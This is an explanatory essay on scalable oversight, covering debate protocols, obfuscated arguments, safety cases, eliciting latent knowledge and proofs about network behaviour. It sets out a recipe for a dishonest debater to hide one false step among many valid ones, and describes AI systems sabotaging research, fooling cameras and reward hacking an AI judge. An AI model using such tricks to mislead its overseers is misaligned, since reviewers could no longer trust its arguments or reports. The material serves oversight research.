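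In 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought split questions about research papers into smaller tasks for a language model. When the final answer was wrong, they read through the intermediate answers, found the task that had failed and split it further or rewrote it. Compared with simpler methods, accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent, and accuracy at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment rose from 53 to 70 per cent. On questions about papers in language processing, it rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

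These results show that people can find a faulty step when they can see all the steps. But Reppert and colleagues could tell which final answers were wrong, whereas nobody would know that a superhuman system's accelerator design contained a faulty step.

Wentworth doubts that hard problems usually split into pieces that people can solve separately. Barstad replies that his networks don't have to be efficient. They could be useful even if reviewing all the nodes that explain a piece of code would take people far longer than writing the code themselves, because models would predict nearly all the reviews.

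### How small errors add up

Even very reliable reviewers struggle to verify long arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, reviewers could let through only about one error in 100,000 steps. The conclusion of an argument with a wrong step may still be true, but the argument no longer establishes it.

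Having several people check each step can greatly reduce errors. Suppose three reviewers check each step, each is wrong one time in a thousand, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, so the chance that it is right about all 1,000 steps is 99.7 per cent.

Having several arguments for the same conclusion also helps. If five arguments each have a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and their errors are independent, there is a chance of about 90 per cent that at least one is entirely correct. Barstad's simulated failures are meant to reward networks that support a conclusion with more than one argument.

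Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, every reviewer makes the same mistake, perhaps because they all learned from the same faulty textbook. Then however many reviewers take part, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right can't rise above about 90 per cent. Models that predict reviewers' judgments may also share mistakes, especially if developers trained them on the same data.

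In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that voting can work over a very long series of steps when conditions are good. They used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their version had 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model chose a single move, and the researchers repeated the call until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. They also discarded overlong or badly formatted replies, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and that it was more likely to repeat the same mistake. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

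The researchers had given the models a correct strategy, so each call only had to apply it to the current position. Few questions about contracts or accelerators come with such a strategy, and reviewers may share a mistaken belief about the answer.

The 37 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that mistakes are accidental. Like the debater whose judge believed that 91 was prime, a dishonest prover can build its argument around a step that every reviewer wrongly accepts, and a larger panel won't stop it. If a scoring function relies on predicted reviews, someone would need to search for such steps before the prover uses them. One purpose of the test for wiggle room is to find them.

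### Safety cases

Engineers already use rules for arguments that no proof assistant could check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore platform operators to submit safety cases to a regulator.

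Engineers start a safety case with a broad claim, such as "the crew can escape from any fire on the platform", and divide it into narrower ones about alarms, fire doors and lifeboats. They keep dividing the claims until each one rests on evidence, such as test results. They often draw the argument as a diagram, with different symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence, so a reviewer can quickly see whether any claim lacks support.

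These conventions require authors to state their premises and describe the setting in which the argument applies. They do much less to control the size of each step. A diagram also doesn't by itself determine how doubt about one claim should affect confidence in the main one, so the reviewer has to use her judgement.

In 2025, Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for an AI system trained through debate. The system does research inside an AI company, and the case is meant to show that it won't sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument relies on four claims:

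- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system won't become much less honest while people are using it.
- The work can tolerate some errors.

Developers could test the claim about skill fairly directly, although they would also need evidence that training had explored enough strategies. Buhl and colleagues propose to support the claim about continued honesty by training the system further while it is in use. The claim about errors limits the case to work where a few mistakes would not be disastrous. The link between winning debates and honesty is harder to establish, because it depends on the debate theorems and on judges who don't make systematic mistakes.

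If a reviewer were 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims, her confidence that all four were true could be as low as 60 per cent, and would be about 66 per cent if the claims were independent. Buhl and colleagues call their case a sketch and list the research problems that would have to be solved before it could be convincing.

Safety cases have since become part of the debate over whether companies should keep training more powerful systems. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before companies continue frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. The protection this would provide depends on who reviews the cases and whether those reviewers can reject them.

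A safety case can follow the conventions and still be badly wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A version of Barstad's test might have exposed the problem. A second team could have used the same format and standards to argue that the aircraft was unsafe. If reviewers had been ready to approve both cases, they would have learned that their approval was little evidence of safety.

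## Can an argument survive every check and still be wrong?

A careful reviewer eventually found the errors in the Nimrod's safety case. But in 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI came across arguments whose errors experts couldn't find, even when they knew the conclusion was false.

### Physics debates before lay judges

Barnes and colleagues used people to stand in for future AI systems. They wanted rules that would let laypeople get correct answers from experts, rather than answers that only sounded good. In each debate, one expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong answer by any means available. A judge who knew less physics than either expert had to decide which answer was right.

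The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One was a version of the iceberg problem, which is whether the water level changes when the ice melts (it doesn't). The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because a small improvement over some weaker method wouldn't show that honesty had a clear advantage.

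At first, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent didn't want to answer, so he pretended not to understand and asked a question of his own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered.

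### A rule for each trick

To stop this kind of evasion, the researchers introduced a fixed format. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round, on a very narrow claim, won the whole debate.

Dishonest debaters then made claims that were each true but misleading in combination. The honest debater couldn't attack any single claim, so Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the claims together supported. The honest debater could choose to continue the debate on that question.

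Cross-examination dealt with debaters who changed the meaning of words such as "the iceberg". A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to answer questions on their behalf, so debaters had a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

When the side choosing the next claim was picked at random, a dishonest debater could also stall by returning to the same question again and again, which could keep the debate from reaching a claim small enough to judge. Under the new rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim, and the debate ended when neither side was willing to do so.

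Barnes and Christiano needed a separate rule for claims about probability. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gets about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less.

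The debaters also had to account for how claims depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not know which is false. If she gives each a 50 per cent chance, the judge can't tell that they conflict. The rules therefore let her say that A has a 50 per cent chance, and that B has no chance if A is true.

### An error that neither side can find

These rules didn't stop what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the error. Only a few steps are wrong, and there are too many steps to search. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Under the earlier rules, judges assumed an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show them a flaw.

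Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its creators made by multiplying two large primes.

Showing that a number isn't prime doesn't require finding its factors. For example, if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*p* − 1</sup> by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, and this calculation doesn't involve its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater applies a more reliable test of this kind to RSA-2048 and proves that the test works.

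The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. We can count only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048, where there is exactly one, so that the example contains a single error. He chooses *X* so that this factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but if she could always tell which, she could find the factor.

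The honest debater can't tell which half of the range contains the factor, so she picks one at random, and the dishonest debater divides it again. After about 1,000 rounds, only one number remains, and the judge can easily check whether it divides RSA-2048. But if she guesses every time, her chance of ending up at the factor is less than 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. Bob didn't have to guess when he and Alice debated the number of primes up to 16, and he won because he could count the primes in each half himself.

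The dishonest debater can also make the same objection as his opponent, insisting that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, although he doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano offer this example only as a simple illustration and don't believe it would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that an error in her proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The lack of a known error would then support her proof but not her opponent's claims. They think the physics arguments are more worrying because those arguments have no such obvious difference between them.

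### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a method a debater can use to defend an answer, whether it is right or wrong. He looks for a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support his answer, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. He then argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer, and defends both points in the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true, or he has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

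The recipe is easiest to analyse in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement with a 50 per cent chance of being true that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater asserts two premises:

- A
- If A, then F

F follows from "A" and "if A, then F" by *modus ponens*, so a checker who only compares words accepts the step. But F is false, and in formal logic "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. The second premise is therefore false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not. One of the premises must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

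He can then split each premise into two new ones using another statement whose truth is unknown. To defend A, for example, he picks a statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if B's truth would make A true, then A is true". If A is false, exactly one of these premises is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After 20 rounds of splitting, he has 1,048,576 premises, of which exactly one is false. Every inference is valid, but nobody can identify the false premise.

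The unknown statement also has to seem relevant. Suppose F is "this accelerator is safe" and A is "the number of primes below 10<sup>50</sup> is even". A judge would immediately reject the premise "if the number of primes below 10<sup>50</sup> is even, this accelerator is safe". If A were a claim about forces or energy, the trick would be much harder to notice.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. In discussion with readers, they added that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that the trick worked on the people trying to stop it, but not how often it would work on others.

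### What the judge sees

Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonestly obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say that it is very unlikely to contain an error and the other say that there is probably an error somewhere. Any step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost any step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks ten. She finds nothing wrong 99 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an honest argument. If she initially gave the argument a 50 per cent chance of being honest, finding ten correct steps should raise this only to about 50.3 per cent.

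Honest arguments aren't necessarily shorter or tidier than dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for some of the puzzles, they had around 30 claims before they had written half of the argument. The largest disagreement about the final claims was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

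The judge could also ask whether the argument matches the debater's actual reasons, but even an honest expert's argument may not match her actual reasons. She may feel that her opponent's approach makes the problem needlessly messy, and she may be right, but she has learned this from doing many physics problems and can't easily prove it.

Mathematicians have had similar trouble without anyone trying to deceive them. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and its error went unnoticed until Percy Heawood found it 11 years later.

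### From exponentially long arguments to short ones

The original theorem from Irving and colleagues covered questions in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP, but only for debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real systems, without unlimited computation, could still find the important parts of the argument by thinking about the problem in clever ways.

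They later called this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computation, people can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. The wizard Merlin writes down a proof, and King Arthur, who may toss coins but has limited time, checks it. The proof can't be longer than Arthur has time to read.

In practice, the debaters therefore have to be able to write out the whole argument. If they can do that, they hardly need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, each side could write its full argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read every step.

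Longer arguments can still be trustworthy if random checks would catch a dishonest debater often enough to affect training. Suppose a developer runs a million training debates, each ending at a random step. If the dishonest debater's arguments have 1,000 steps and one error, about 1,000 debates will end at an error. The debater loses those debates, so training can discourage dishonesty. With a trillion steps and one error, the chance that any of the million debates ends at an error is only about one in a million.

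Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that trustworthy arguments may have to be either small relative to the computation used in training or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For those decisions, people would need either a type of argument in which debaters can reliably spot errors or a way to trust what a model has learned from data. A proposal called learning the prior aims to provide the second.

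*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to expose some obfuscated arguments. When Alice splits a problem into smaller ones, Bob may challenge her to solve a similar problem for which he has planted a solution. With RSA-2048, for instance, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her which part of the range contains the smaller one. If she can't tell, she has no good reason to claim she knows where RSA-2048 has no factors. The approach works only when Bob can create a similar enough problem, and it's not clear how he would do this for a legal contract.

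### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, proposes an answer and defends it. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely her claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward in proportion to how likely he thinks her answer is.
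2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob predicts how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. His predictions imply a new probability for the main claim.
4. If this new probability differs from his old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
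5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the gap between that decision and Bob's probability determines the reward.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he wants probabilities that she can't correct.

Suppose Alice claims that all ten calculations in an engineering report are right. Both debaters know that one is wrong, but neither knows which. In the earlier kind of debate, Bob would have to pick one calculation and would find the error only 10 per cent of the time.

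Now Bob can give Alice's main claim a probability of zero and each calculation a 90 per cent chance of being right. These numbers are consistent because he thinks that exactly one calculation is wrong. Alice picks a calculation and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten, the judge finds that the calculation is right, and Alice gains 0.1. Otherwise, she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

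If all ten calculations are right and Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice always gains 0.1. She therefore gains slightly more from honesty than from obfuscation. With 1,000 calculations, Bob could reject a correct report while giving each calculation only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and Alice would gain 0.001. The guarantee therefore holds only if the argument itself meets a condition.

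### Which arguments are stable enough?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Suppose Bob's prediction for every subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the answer his predictions imply for the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε. If ρ is smaller, a dishonest Bob has to misjudge at least one subclaim by more to reject a correct conclusion.

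The paper's example of a stable argument is about drug trials. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority of the studies support it. To make this claim false, Bob must overturn at least two of the eight, since six is not a majority of twelve. If he spreads his doubts evenly, he has to give each of the eight a 25 per cent chance of being overturned. The argument is therefore 4-stable, and it would still be with 1,200 studies in the same proportions. If Bob is lying, Alice can pick any of the eight studies and gain 0.25.

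A mathematical proof is different. If a proof has twelve necessary steps, Bob can reject the conclusion while giving each step only a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong. That proof is 12-stable, and a proof with 1,000 necessary steps is 1,000-stable. Every step could be correct, but because the conclusion depends on all of them, the protocol gains little over checking each one.

Stability has a large effect on how many training debates are needed when a debate has several rounds. With twelve subclaims per round and five rounds, the full argument has 12<sup>5</sup>, or 248,832, final claims. If each round is 4-stable, training needs on the order of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, debates to get a useful signal. If every subclaim is essential, it needs on the order of 12<sup>5</sup> debates, about as many as there are final claims. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching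 Bob late in the debate makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

The theorem guarantees Alice a certain average reward if she is honest, her argument is stable and she can answer all of its subclaims correctly. If she often lies, Bob can keep her average reward below this amount. He can do this even when her argument is unstable, so the protocol doesn't need stability to be sound. But the stability requirement makes the protocol less complete, because it rejects a true answer if the only argument Alice knows for it is unstable.

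This guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so a judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The proof also lets Bob's computation grow about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. Finally, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter.

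The main theorem originally contained an error because the definition of stability was faulty. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and all three are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could use Lean for mathematical subclaims, where every step must be correct, and keep prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

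### Does this solve the problem?

When the protocol came out in 2025, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She found the paper's title a bit misleading. The researchers themselves had said they didn't know whether most questions had stable arguments in practice.

In the discussion that followed, defenders of the protocol asked Barnes whether she already knew that obfuscation prevents honest arguments from winning but doesn't have to let false ones through. She said she had always thought of it this way. People can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, like the official who approves no accelerator designs. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol did this for the examples she and Christiano had given.

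Barnes sees two main reasons for hope. First, the problem might be rare in practice. For example, her recipe might not work for every claim, or the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might find a way to tell when debaters could find an error if there was one. Debaters who understand a proof can often judge quickly whether a lemma is plausible, even if the written proof is long and depends on every step. In the RSA example, by contrast, nobody has a comparable sense of where the factor is.

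### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They tested versions of Meta's Llama model with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long reading passages. A stronger model took the place of the human judge.

The models barely learned anything. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, even though it was given the passage, and the prover produced subclaims barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. Training the largest version for 120 rounds took four days and didn't solve these problems.

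Guan and Hou argue that the rewards in the theory don't easily translate into behavior that models can learn. Their results are consistent with this, but the models may also have been too weak to play either role. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden errors. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts instead of the protocol's rewards. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to train small models than of whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

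Other experiments with simpler forms of debate have been more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when researchers trained a single model to score well with an AI judge on mathematical tasks, its scores kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate could reduce this effect.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tested having models write several answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks included programming and formal proofs. Choosing from only ten answers raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, although in some cases the selection began to favour answers that benefited from the judge's mistakes. Adding rounds of debate reduced this problem. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference, so most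 of the benefit seems to come from having any reasonable critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate was better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

These experiments used problems with known answers, so accuracy was easy to measure, but they were not designed to hide an error from both debaters. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute want to build collections of questions that test for this, because they think most studies since 2020 have been too limited to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like well-trained human judges to study each debate closely, and she would count a method as successful only if they reached the right answer very reliably.

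In one proposed test, two debaters argue over whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. It isn't clear what independent evidence she could offer.

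## Can learned knowledge be checked when no one can write the argument down?

Every form of debate needs an argument that someone can state. A pathologist who has examined tens of thousands of tissue samples may recognise a cancer within seconds, and later tests may show that she is nearly always right. If a patient asks how she knows, she can describe the shape of some cells, but a layperson who memorised her description would do far worse. She learned most of what she knows from past samples and couldn't write it down as premises and steps.

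A hospital can still rely on her, because it can compare her diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. If 970 of her last 1,000 diagnoses were right, and the next sample comes from the same mix of patients, her next diagnosis is about 97 per cent likely to be right.

Much of a neural network's knowledge may be like hers, because the network learned it by generalising from data, the second of the two ways of knowing that Barnes and Christiano describe. A model can write out a chain of thought before it answers, but the text may leave out the learned patterns that produced the answer.

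### When a track record stops helping

Beth Barnes shows how a good record can mislead in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Suppose a network learns dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The network can identify every husky in those photos by learning that a photo with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. It then does as well on those photos as a network that has learned what huskies look like, but it would fail to recognise a husky on grass.

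Anyone who suspects this problem can test the network on a few huskies on grass, but no such test exists for questions that nobody can answer. Suppose a system has correctly answered 10,000 questions about accelerators that engineers were able to check. It may have learned how accelerators behave or what engineers would conclude. Either would produce the right answer to all 10,000 questions, so the record is no evidence for one over the other, and another 10,000 of the same kind wouldn't help. The two give different answers on the designs that engineers don't understand, which are the ones they need help with.

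### Putting the assumptions into words

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes that people, instead of the network, should decide how to generalise from old questions to new ones. The method searches for a text, *Z*, of assumptions about the world that people find plausible and that predicts the known data well. People then use *Z* to answer new questions. For the dog photos, the procedure would work as follows.

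1. A search program proposes a text *Z* with instructions for recognising each breed.
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are, without looking at the labelled photos. This gives Prior(*Z*).
3. People look at one photo *x* at a time and say how likely each label *y* would be if the instructions were true. This gives P(*y* | *x*, *Z*).
4. The program revises the text to get the highest possible value of log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum covers all the labelled photos.
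5. People use the best text to label a random sample of the new photos. A network learns to imitate their labels and then labels the rest.

The program may try millions of texts, so other networks learn to predict the judgements in steps 2 and 3. The table below shows how the score would work for ten photos of huskies on snow, using natural logarithms and invented probabilities.

| Instructions | Plausibility | Probability of the right label for each photo | Score |
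|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 95% | −5.1 |
| A husky is any dog in a photo whose bottom half is white | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | −14.3 |
| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | 10% | −27.6 |

The first two sets of instructions fit the photos equally well, but people choose the first because they know that a breed doesn't depend on the weather. The third sounds as reasonable as the first but predicts the labels badly. Someone who follows the first set will then label a husky on grass correctly.

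The people in this procedure judge whether a text is believable and what it implies about a single case. They never have to study the whole collection of photos. The network in step 5 still generalises, but only from a random sample of the new photos to the rest of the same collection, which is the kind of generalisation networks do best.

Even so, step 5 guarantees only that the answers are good on average. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on *N* answers and then gives 10*N* more. If each answer has a 1/(10*N*) chance of being catastrophic, the network has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method needs further protection against failures too rare to appear in training, but he thought it still helped, because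 without it people wouldn't even know which answers were bad.

### When the text is too long to read

A few pages may be enough for dog breeds, but to match a network trained on billions of examples, *Z* might have to be trillions of words long. Nobody could read all of it, let alone judge how plausible it was. Judging each sentence separately wouldn't be enough, because sentences that are plausible on their own can contradict one another.

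In 2020, Christiano proposed having two AI systems debate what to predict about a question, assuming that everything in *Z* is true. Each would quote short passages of *Z* to a human judge, who would not need to understand most of it. Another model would produce any passage on request, so nobody would have to write out all of *Z*. He preferred to structure *Z* as a tree rather than one continuous text, with each branch leading from a complex idea to slightly simpler ones until it reached something a person could read.

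The method then depends on debate, so it shares debate's weaknesses, including obfuscated arguments. Christiano later said that this problem was part of why he moved away from very long texts. He now expected *Z* to be about as large as the network, and thought that if it had to be competitive, it would probably look a lot like the network's weights, the values that training adjusts. He conceded that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem.

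Some knowledge may also be very hard to express in language. Barnes asks how a blind person could label the dog photos from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by doing arithmetic on individual pixels. A network with labelled parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears", would make the task much easier, because the person could use the ear detector without knowing how it works. *Z* could therefore be a labelled network instead of a text.

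The labels might be wrong. For example, calling the snow detector a husky detector would work perfectly on the training photos. Barnes hopes people would notice that it responds to white pixels and ignores ears and tails, and so find the label implausible. But people already know a lot about dogs, and she is less sure what labels would help anyone understand a network that predicts how proteins fold.

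A commenter on *notes on learning the prior* saw two ways to stay safe if people can read only part of what a model knows. The unreadable part might be too small to matter, or people might find a way to access the model's knowledge and restrict the model to acting on the part they can read.

### Asking the network what it knows

People could also ask the network directly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why its answer might not match what it knows. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation that Christiano founded.

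In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it.

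To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If its answers were honest, people could reject the bad plan without understanding how the thief got in.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator would find the point with the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video.

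| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The third case can't appear in the training data with the right label, because the labelers would be fooled too. If it appears with the wrong label, training rewards the human simulator for copying the mistake. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the system could look for plans that fool all of them.

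Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, and they find it plausible that the easiest way to answer the questions is to translate what the predictor has already worked out. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so one researcher proposes a way to train the reporter and another tries to describe a situation in which it would fail. A single believable failure counts against the proposal, even if it is unlikely. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

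Experiments offer some encouragement to people who care more about likely outcomes than worst cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The researchers then fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to the models' internal values. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, so the model still contained the knowledge in a form that was fairly easy to extract. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could check the probes. On a question that no person can answer, nobody could tell whether a probe had found the truth or what people would believe.

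### Proofs about the network itself

A network's weights are numbers that its developers can read, and running the network is arithmetic. A claim about how often it gives the right answer is therefore mathematical, and someone can try to prove it without querying the network.

The easiest proof to find is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers, but this is infeasible for most networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs by studying how a network's weights carry out a task, which is called mechanistic interpretability. What they learned let them skip most of the inputs.

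They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, but with a single layer. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They used much the same procedure, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copying the number that received the most.

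Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. If someone misunderstands how the network works, the guaranteed minimum may be lower than it could be, but it will still be correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to test explanations of a network, wherever they came from. An accurate and simple explanation leads to a strong guarantee with little calculation.

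In one proof, the program checks only simplified inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the simplified versions include 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network gives the right answer for every simplified version of an input, it also gives the right answer for the input itself. Faster proofs also replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about what the approximations leave out.

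| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplified inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplified inputs and approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantees fall only because of what the proofs fail to capture. Some of the other fast proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Guarantees were generally stronger when the explanations behind them matched the network more closely.

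The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 each point up or down independently, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1. But a proof has to allow for the case in which they all point the same way and add up to 100. In one attempt, the researchers approximated several parts of a network separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers.

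### Estimating when a proof is out of reach

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) had already proposed a general way to reason like this, called a heuristic argument. Its main rule is to treat two things as independent until someone shows how they are related.

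Mathematicians often argue this way about prime numbers. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. But a random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so if the two numbers in a pair were prime independently of each other, we would expect about *N*/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup> such pairs up to *N*, which grows without limit. The two numbers are not fully independent, since if one is odd, so is the other. Accounting for this and other known relationships raises the estimate by about 30 per cent.

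A smaller example is a logical formula with 20 variables, each true or false, and 40 clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to count how many of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, ways to set the variables make every clause true.

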